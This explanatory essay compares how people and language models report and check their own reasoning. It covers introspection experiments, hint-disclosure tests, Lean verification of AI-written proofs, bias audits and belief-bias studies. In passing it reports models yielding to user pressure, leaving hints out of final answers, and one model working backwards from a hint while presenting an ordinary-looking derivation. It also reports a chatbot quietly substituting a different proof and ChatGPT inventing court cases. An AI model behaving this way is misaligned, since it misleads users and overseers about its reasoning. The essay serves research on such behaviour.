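Wu tested how much the models relied on their explanations by having them reply with only a label, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu concludes that detection depends on matching text and not on genuine self-monitoring. This conclusion fits DeepSeek-R1 better than it fits the fifteen models as a group, because acceptance rose significantly in only four of them and six still caught nearly every false account. DeepSeek-R1 could still read the label it had given, so its failure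 may have more to do with deferring to the user than with forgetting what it chose.

Models do defer when a user pressures them. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Half of the thirteen models with usable results switched at least 91.4% of the time. This is a different weakness from choice blindness, because Wu hadn't misled the models about their choices. Wu didn't put the same pressure on people, so we can't tell whether they would have switched less often.

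People missed most of the swaps even though they could have remembered their choices. The models could have caught many of the swaps they noticed by reading their first reply. It isn't obvious how to make the swaps equally hard for people and models to detect. An experimenter could delete the model's first reply, but the model would then have no record of having chosen and could only judge the pair again.

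### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did something like putting a particular thought into Anthropic's Claude models and then asking whether they noticed it. No experimenter can run that test on a person.

As a model reads and writes, numbers called activations pass through its layers. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average of its activations for the same prompt with many other words. This left a pattern associated with dust. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might plant a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a planted thought.

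An answer counted as a success only if the model reported a planted thought before it named the concept. If it named the concept first, the pattern might have pushed it to write "dust", and it could then have inferred the planted thought from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It never reported a planted thought in 100 trials where nothing had been planted. Planting concepts also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result.

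In one failed trial, with "ocean" planted, the model reported no unusual thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept had affected what it wrote without the model detecting it, much as the moving cord helped Maier's participants without their knowing. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Even successful answers often included colourful details about how the thought felt, which the experiment could not confirm.

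Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to choice blindness. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had planted the activation pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model more often claimed the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Planting the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model was therefore checking the word against its earlier activations as well as the text. Wu's experiment couldn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

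Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no such ability in eight smaller open-weight models. He altered their internal computations in some runs, left them alone in others, and asked each time whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the answers scored 0.5007. But a simple statistical classifier that read the activations directly could distinguish the altered runs with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, so the activations contained information that the answers didn't reflect. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but reported less confidence in it when Ferrara had altered something.

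Ferrara tested different models from Lindsey's, and they were much smaller than the leading ones, so the result doesn't refute Lindsey's. At least one small model could detect such changes after being trained to report them, correctly classifying all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. Ferrara also describes a dispute about what successes like Lindsey's mean. Other researchers have found that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they were given. If so, a model may be noticing that something is odd without knowing that the oddity is in its own processing.

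### Could another model do as well?

Researchers disagree about whether models pass a version of the observer control in which other models are the outside observers. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to a question without answering it. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could, which looks like privileged access, a way of learning facts about itself that outside observers lack.

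In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested models on judgements about language and, according to Atkinson and colleagues, found that similarity largely explained any advantage a model had in predicting itself. A model is good at predicting other models that resemble it, and it resembles itself most. In the same way, a woman might predict her identical twin's answers very well without access to her twin's mind.

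The human evidence gives less support to this kind of explanation, because observers did no better when they resembled the person they were watching. But two people of the same age and race may still be much less alike than two models with the same design, so the people may not have been similar enough for the effect to appear.

Even accurate self-prediction might not show that a model knows how it reaches its answers. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could compute its response silently and then report whatever feature of it the question asks about. If someone asks you for the third letter of the word you would use for a large grey animal with a trunk, you can think "elephant" and correctly say "e" without learning anything about how you arrived at that answer. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in modelling themselves, and attributes it to access to their own learned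 concepts, but he wouldn't call it introspection. He favours a definition that Song and other colleagues proposed in a second paper, which requires a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Some newer evidence is harder to attribute to imitation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether its answer to a question would change if a hint were removed. They based the correct replies in the training data on the model's behaviour before this training. The model's behaviour changed slightly during training, so some of those replies no longer described it. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% on decisions about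 whether to refuse a request.

A model that had only memorised its training examples should have kept describing its old behaviour. The researchers also checked that the new behaviour hadn't become easier for any outside model to explain. But the effect appeared only when training kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

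### Looking for a shared cause

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether a report and the behaviour it describes have the same internal source. Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that made choices for fictional characters. Both models in a pair learned from the same character's choices and chose almost equally well, but one accurately reported how it weighed the factors in its choices and the other didn't.

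The researchers estimated how much each component of a small trained add-on contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. They compared the two patterns using a measure that is 1 when the patterns match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The inaccurate models may have stored the preferences in layers too late for the reporting process to use them.

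This method doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it could eventually help with claims that outsiders can't check. It can't yet be relied on to show that a particular model's reports are accurate, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some of the accurate models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", whose accounts are true but aren't based on the real cause. The human equivalent would be a manager who blames the CV because managers usually do, and happens to be right.

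Guo and colleagues found a similar sign of a shared cause. They copied activations from one question to another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model whose explanations had fitted its old behaviour better.

### The hint test that people have not taken

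No known study gives people and models the same hint test, so nobody knows whether people would mention hints more often than models do. The low rates at which models disclose hints therefore don't show that models are less open about such influences than people are.

Maier's experiment with the two cords is an imperfect human baseline for hint tests of models. Maier questioned people persistently, whereas a hint test usually counts what a model mentions without being asked. His participants may also never have noticed that the cord was a hint. In a hint test, a person who reads that a Stanford professor favours answer B has plainly seen the hint, so the test would measure whether she admits its influence at least as much as whether she knows about it.

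A fair comparison would also need to use the same kind of report from people and models. Young found that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A think-aloud report is the closest human counterpart to a chain of thought, while a short written justification is closer to a final answer. If a researcher compared GPT-OSS-120B with people's written justifications, the model could appear to acknowledge most hints or none, depending on whether the researcher used its chains of thought or its final answers.

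Researchers could run such an experiment by giving people the multiple-choice questions from a model's hint test, adding the professor's opinion for a random half of them, and asking everyone to think aloud. They couldn't tell which individuals the hint had swayed, but they could calculate an upper limit on the share of them who disclosed it. Suppose the professor favors B, and 20 out of 100 people choose B without the hint and 50 out of 100 with it. If the hint drives nobody away from B, it has swayed about 30 people. If 12 of the 50 mention the professor as a reason, then at most 12 of those 30, or 40%, disclosed the influence. Researchers could compare that figure with a model's, as long as the same judge assessed both sets of reports.

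## Can others check the reasoning without trusting the reasoner's account of it?

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who died in 1920, filled notebooks with thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs, and credited a goddess with revealing some of them to him in dreams. Nobody can check that account, but other mathematicians have since proved nearly all the formulas, and their proofs hold whether or not his account is true.

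The same goes for a calculation. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 may misremember how she did it, but anyone with a pencil can still confirm that the answer is 765. A legal argument can also be checked this way, though less completely. A judge who rules against a tenant cites a clause in the lease, a statute and some earlier cases. The tenant's lawyer can look them up and appeal if they don't support the ruling, without knowing what went through the judge's mind. But the lawyer can't look up how much weight the clause deserves against an earlier case, and the law often leaves room for either result, so a judge who dislikes tenants could keep ruling against them and give a respectable argument each time.

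Other judgements have no stated steps to test. A dermatologist may glance at a mole and say it is cancer. A laboratory can check whether she was right about this mole, but nobody can examine how she reached the diagnosis. Nobody can examine how a hiring manager formed the impression that an applicant wouldn't fit in, either.

Where people do set out their reasons, somebody competent still has to check them.

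### How well people check each other

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argued in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason in order to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them, rather than to reach better conclusions on their own. If this argumentative theory is right, people can be lax about their own arguments, since a listener will object to a bad one, but they need to be stricter with arguments from others, who may be trying to mislead them.

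Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) adapted the choice blindness trick in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants answered logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of those who didn't recognise it, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected it. They rejected their own bad arguments more often than their good ones, so they weren't just being contrary.

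About half the participants noticed the trick, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out, and the researchers excluded them from the 56% figure. Those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so the remaining participants had more bad arguments to reject. If everyone who noticed would have stood by what they wrote, the share of the whole group rejecting their own arguments would be about 28%.

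Discussion can help a lot when the right answer is easy to recognise. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A alone, or A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't need checking, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it.

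In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, which Mercier and Sperber cite, 9% of people working alone solved the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it alone, a group of six has only a 43% chance (1 − 0.91⁶) of including someone who would. Some groups must therefore have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

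Reviewers of scientific papers do much worse. Sara Schroter and her colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* sent reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they caught most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Training some of the reviewers between papers made only a slight difference. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

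Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. Two reviewers who each catch 29% of its errors would together catch about half, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

### From twelve referees to a computer

Mathematics should be easier for people to check than medicine, because in principle a proof contains everything a reader needs, but some proofs involve more calculations than referees can check. The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by oranges stacked in a pyramid. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined about 300 pages of argument with an enormous number of computer calculations. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't check all the calculations.

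Hales wasn't satisfied with 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to rewrite the whole argument as a formal proof. He and his collaborators finished it in 2014. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one.

Many mathematicians now check proofs in Lean, a programming language in which both the theorem and its proof are written as code. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before it. According to *Paper2Lean* (2026), which describes an automated system for translating papers into Lean, people have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

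Mercier and Sperber (2019) remark that a proof convinces a competent audience equally well whether it comes from a scoundrel or a very honest person. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it, so the audience doesn't need to be able to follow it.

Formalising proofs used to take experts years, but AI models have made it far quicker. In September 2026, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, the company could do it in 30 hours. A start-up, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages and that nobody had fully understood. Axiom says that in the process it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. Human readers had missed these errors, but all of them were minor and correctable.

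### Checking what a model produces

People can also check much of what a language model writes without asking it how it reached its answer. For example, they can run a program it wrote, though this tests only the cases they think to try. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but the wrong one for 2100.

If a model cites sources, a reader can look them up without relying on the model. In 2023, two lawyers in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The airline's lawyers searched for the cases, couldn't find them and told the judge, who fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Checking a citation to a real case takes longer, because somebody has to read the case to see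 whether it supports the claim.

Formal proof is the most thorough of these checks, and OpenAI has tried it on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with formal versions in Lean. It offers summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders know very little about how the model found the rest.

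*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that, according to the notes in OpenAI's repository, about 156 of the 372 main results (roughly 42%) have Lean formalisations. Quanta Magazine reports about a third, but the repository's own count is probably more accurate.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publishing them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, clarify assumptions or correct a claim. Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*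 (2026) cites a *Scientific American* report that experts detected it.

Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on such an error. For results without a Lean proof, readers have to find any mistakes themselves. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that nobody has formalised. An error in one result can also undermine others that rely on it. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) lists both as unconfirmed.

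One of the strongest formalised results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery. A mathematician who doubts the theorem can start by reading that statement. Leech and colleagues also link to a replication of the check.

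### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Someone still has to read the formal statement, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes it, not that it says what the author meant. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some number *x* satisfies 1/*x* = 0, since *x* = 0 satisfies it. A person who read that statement in the ordinary sense would think Lean had proved something false.

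Leaving out a condition can also change what a theorem means. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's collection that requires a shape built from triangles to be two-dimensional. The formal version omits this requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. Dropping a condition from a theorem about every shape of some kind makes the theorem broader and harder to prove. But if the theorem is that a certain shape exists, dropping a condition makes it easier to prove, and the proof may produce a shape that doesn't meet the original condition.

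A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the expression is 1. They asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean code, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

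They also found mismatches in a much bigger case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the written paper controls a quantity by using four extra derivatives of a function, which assumes a certain degree of smoothness. The closest step in the Lean code needs five, so its result is weaker, and it uses a different calculation. In another step, on pressure, both the formula and the argument for it differ.

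Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Once experts have confirmed that the code states the right theorem, readers can rely on it to know that the theorem is true, but anyone who turns to the paper to learn why it is true has to check the paper separately.

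Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their argument covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones. Ordinary papers seem easier to translate. Experts who audited *Paper2Lean*'s translations of 20 papers on mathematical optimisation judged 473 of 494 items faithful to the source. The other 21 had also passed Lean's check, and only the audit revealed the discrepancies, which the researchers then repaired.

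People may not need to read much to catch such problems. The main theorem of one project, on the random motion of particles, depends on 227 definitions and results, and *LeanReviewBench* describes a tool that picks out 14 of them for a person to check. Five physicists did a similar check on a later OpenAI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. They confirmed that the formal statement, part of about a million lines of code, matched the first half of the official problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof, Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. They accepted the result anyway, which was reasonable because they had checked the part that Lean couldn't.

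### Running the same case ten thousand times

Few decisions outside mathematics have proofs. The stated reason for a decision may fit the facts in the case file without being the real reason. Changing one of those facts and asking for the decision again can reveal a mismatch. This test is far easier to run on a model than on a manager, because an auditor can start each run in a new conversation, with no trace of the last.

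Detecting a small bias takes many repetitions. Suppose a model rejects applicants with one kind of name 50% of the time and otherwise identical applicants with another kind of name 52% of the time. In 100 runs of each, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 percentage points, which would hide the difference. In 10,000 runs of each, the chance gap shrinks to about 0.7 points, so the 2-point difference stands out. The same test isn't practical with a human manager, because no manager will read 20,000 applications for an experiment.

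Experiments on people have to spread the test cases over many decision-makers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. This was strong evidence that employers as a group were discriminating. But most employers received only about four CVs, so an applicant couldn't have used the results to show that a particular firm had discriminated against her.

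Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein later argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect. Laws against discrimination often require a court to work out why someone made a decision, but people can hide their motives and may not know them. The designers of a hiring algorithm have to choose what it will predict, such as first-year sales, and which past employees it will learn from. Those choices can leave a record that a court can examine. A court can also ask what the algorithm would have done with a different applicant. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that reading the code may not show how an algorithm will behave, but outsiders can try the algorithm on new cases without understanding its code.

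Their argument depends on rules that make firms keep these records and let others see them. A firm that deletes its training data, or replaces the model before anyone can test it, is no easier to hold to account than a manager who has forgotten the interview. They also had in mind algorithms that firms train for one kind of decision. A court would learn less from the records of a general-purpose language model, which is trained on a vast body of text that nobody chose with hiring in mind. But the court could still rerun cases on the model, and this half of the argument is more useful for testing a chatbot.

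Rerunning a model with changed inputs can also mislead an auditor. If the auditor changes an applicant's name from Emily to Greg but leaves a women's college on the CV, the model may still infer that the applicant is a woman, in which case the test will miss some of the bias. If the decision does change, that shows the fact mattered but not that it mattered unfairly, since some facts should affect the decision, such as a driving licence when the job is driving a van.

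Researchers with full access to a model can also check its reasoning by looking inside it, without asking the model anything. This is how they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from a hint while writing out what looked like an ordinary derivation. But a finding like that requires specialists to study a single answer, and most people affected by a model's decisions have no access to its internals.

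### More than anyone can read

OpenAI estimates that the average result in its October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, whereas the referees of the Kepler proof spent years checking one paper. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae, he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, and he warned that acceptance would take time.

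The writing makes checking harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. This roughly fits Mercier and Sperber's prediction that a speaker's standing affects how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort.

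Readers of a formal proof don't have to check its steps, but they still have to work out what the steps mean. OpenAI's release includes a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told him that the text read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

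Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have spared readers some work, but it would have delayed results that may well be right. In hiring, medicine and most legal work, there is no formal proof to wait for. If a manager turns down ten people a week, a colleague could check the reasons against the CVs in an afternoon. When a model turns down 10,000 people, each reason is as easy to check as the manager's, but checking them all would mean reading the applications, which the firm probably bought the model to avoid.

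The firm could at least check a random sample. If 3% of the model's reasons didn't fit the CVs, 100 randomly chosen rejections would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, so a clean sample would be fairly good evidence that the rate was below 3%. But 3% of 10,000 is 300 people, and a sample of 100 would miss nearly all of them.

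## Do people and language models make the same kinds of mistakes?

Someone who checks a model's reasons is unlikely to catch a mistake that she would make herself. Geoffrey Hinton thinks people and models make mistakes in much the same way, and Gary Marcus disagrees. Experiments support each of them on some tasks. One mistake that people and early models both made is rare in the best newer models.

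### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People sometimes judge an argument by whether its conclusion is plausible instead of whether it follows from the premises, which psychologists call belief bias. Jonathan Evans and his colleagues tested this in 1983 with arguments like the following. Suppose no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones can't be. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because expensive cigarettes might be the only addictive things. Only 46% of people accepted the first kind of argument, which is valid but has a conclusion that hardly anyone believes, while 92% accepted the second kind, which is invalid but has a true conclusion.

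*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 later studies with 993 participants. The analysis separately measured how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones and how readily they say "valid". A plausible conclusion made people readier to say "valid", but it generally didn't make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

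Early language models, like people, tended to call an argument valid if they expected its conclusion to be true. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found this in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* by giving people and models such as GPT-3.5 the same newly written problems. The problems that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same type.

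People's and models' mistakes were less alike on the Wason card puzzle. The published version of the study, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, breaks the answers down by card. The models got the puzzle right more often than people did. People's usual mistake is to turn over the even number. When the models were wrong, they picked the consonant, which can't break the rule, more often than people did.

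These models are now several generations old. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten newer ones, including Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The table compares Qwen3-14B's share of correct judgements with that of the people in the 1983 study.

| Argument | People, 1983 | Qwen3-14B, answer only | Qwen3-14B, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
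| Valid, plausible conclusion | 92% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 46% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 8% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 92% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias by taking the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments, and averaging the two gaps. For people, the gaps are 46 and 84 points, for an average of 65. For Qwen3-14B, the average is 21 points when it doesn't write out its steps and less than 2 when it does. The people and the model judged different sets of arguments, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. People erred most often by accepting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed, whereas the model erred most often by rejecting valid arguments for false conclusions.

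Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They averaged a model's activations when it called arguments valid, subtracted the average when it called them invalid, and did the same for statements it called true or false. The two patterns were similar, scoring 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means unrelated. Adding the pattern for "true" could make a model call an invalid argument valid. People may have the same bias for a different reason.

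In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Twelve did better when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones than when logic and belief conflicted. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points. The four best models got at least 99% of the arguments right and had gaps of less than 2 points.

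The larger gaps are partly an artefact of how the researchers labelled the arguments. Half the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable, so most of the arguments in the group where logic and belief conflict were valid. A model that answered "invalid" every time would have a gap of about 52 points without any belief bias. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B at 46.9 points, accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. This problem doesn't affect the best models' results, because a model that gets 99% right can have only a small bias of any kind. On short textbook arguments, at least, the best models are now much less prone to belief bias than the people in Evans's experiment.

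### When thinking it through makes things worse

Writing out the steps nearly removed Qwen3-14B's belief bias, but on some tasks people do worse when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six such tasks from psychology, with and without a chain of thought. On three of them, most of the models also did worse with a chain of thought.

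In the first task, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow them. They can often tell without being able to say how, and asking them to explain makes them less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Guessing would give 50%.

The second task was to recognise a face among five that all fitted the same description, so words were little help. Describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. All six models tested also did worse with a chain of thought, though for one the drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51.2%.

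The third task was to sort ten vehicles into two groups by trial and error. One feature gave the right group for eight of the ten, and another, such as the licence plate, identified each vehicle individually. People who try to explain the groups look for a general rule and are slow to learn the exceptions. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out its steps. With written steps, it often hadn't learned all ten vehicles when the researchers stopped it after 15 passes. It got stuck at eight out of ten, which is the score for following the rule and ignoring the exceptions. When the researchers told it firmly to match licence plates, writing out steps no longer slowed it down, so the writing had been a problem only because it led the model to look for a general rule.

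On the other three tasks, the parallel mostly failed:

- People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. On one set of questions, GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% with written steps, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2%.
- People judge better how far a glass of water can tilt before it spills if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. For the models, which have never held a glass, written steps made no reliable difference.
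- People who deliberated over four flats chose worse than people who had been distracted. Most models chose better with written steps, and on the easiest choices Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95%.

Liu and colleagues accept that changes to the tasks may explain some of these mismatches. In the experiment with flats, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and had to rely on memory, but the models could reread everything. People with a printed list might also have benefited from deliberation.

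The models in that study are also out of date, but newer models can still become less accurate when they reason. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that thinking mode made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on several simple tasks with letters. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested questions about what other people believe and found that slow thinking hurt performance on complex problems, while extra effort made no difference on simpler ones.

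The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says that accuracy often rises and then falls as a model's chain of reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers tend to come with longer chains. The link between wrong answers and longer chains is weak evidence that length causes errors, since a hard question can produce both.

Losing an unspoken pattern may sometimes be a good thing. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that tests of implicit bias may draw on the same kind of pattern learning as picking up a hidden grammar from strings of letters. If so, written reasoning could weaken a stereotype for the same reason that it weakens a model's grasp of the grammar.

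### Similar scores, different mistakes

People and models can also reach the same score by making different mistakes. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had 50 people and a range of models play a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. Some buttons may be blocked during the rounds.

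A perfect player wins 67.8% of these games. People won about 61%, and so did GPT-5 mini, one of the best models. To find out why players fell short, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won using the results each player had collected. The difference between that figure and 67.8% is the loss from pressing the wrong buttons, and the rest of the loss comes from drawing the wrong conclusion.

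| | Lost by pressing the wrong buttons | Lost by drawing the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Reasoning models at high effort, on average | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

In a game where players press buttons to find the odd one out, people were good at gathering evidence but worse at combining it, while the models were good at combining evidence but worse at gathering it. The best way to gather evidence in this game is to press the available button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one out. The models were good at picking the most likely button for their final answer but much worse at doing so when choosing what to press, even though one of them wrote more reasoning about its presses than about its answers.

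People and models had matching instructions, which makes this one of the better comparisons. But people played on a screen that wouldn't let them press a blocked button, while the models played in text and could waste a round by choosing one, which may account for some of their losses. If losses from poor button choices and losses from wrong answers add up, a team in which a person pressed the buttons and a model named the answer would win about 63% of games, slightly more than either alone.

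### Noisy people and uneven models

Experts often disagree about the same case. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit at an insurance company where underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters' quotes to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so if one underwriter asked for $9,500, another might well ask for $16,700. The book calls this unwanted variation noise. It is a separate problem from people being wrong about their own reasons, since both underwriters could explain their quotes accurately and the customer's premium would still depend on who was free.

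A firm that used one model for every quote would remove the differences between underwriters, but the quote might then depend on how somebody worded the request. Poddar and colleagues gave models each argument in four versions with the same logic: the original, one with the premises in a different order, one with nonsense in place of the real words, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave all four versions the same verdict 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 51.9% of the time. A consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, since Llama 3.2 3B was consistent 75% of the time largely because it rejected nearly every argument.

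People's answers also depend on how a problem is worded. Lampinen and colleagues note that far more people solve the Wason puzzle when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 than when the cards show letters and numbers, though the logic is the same.

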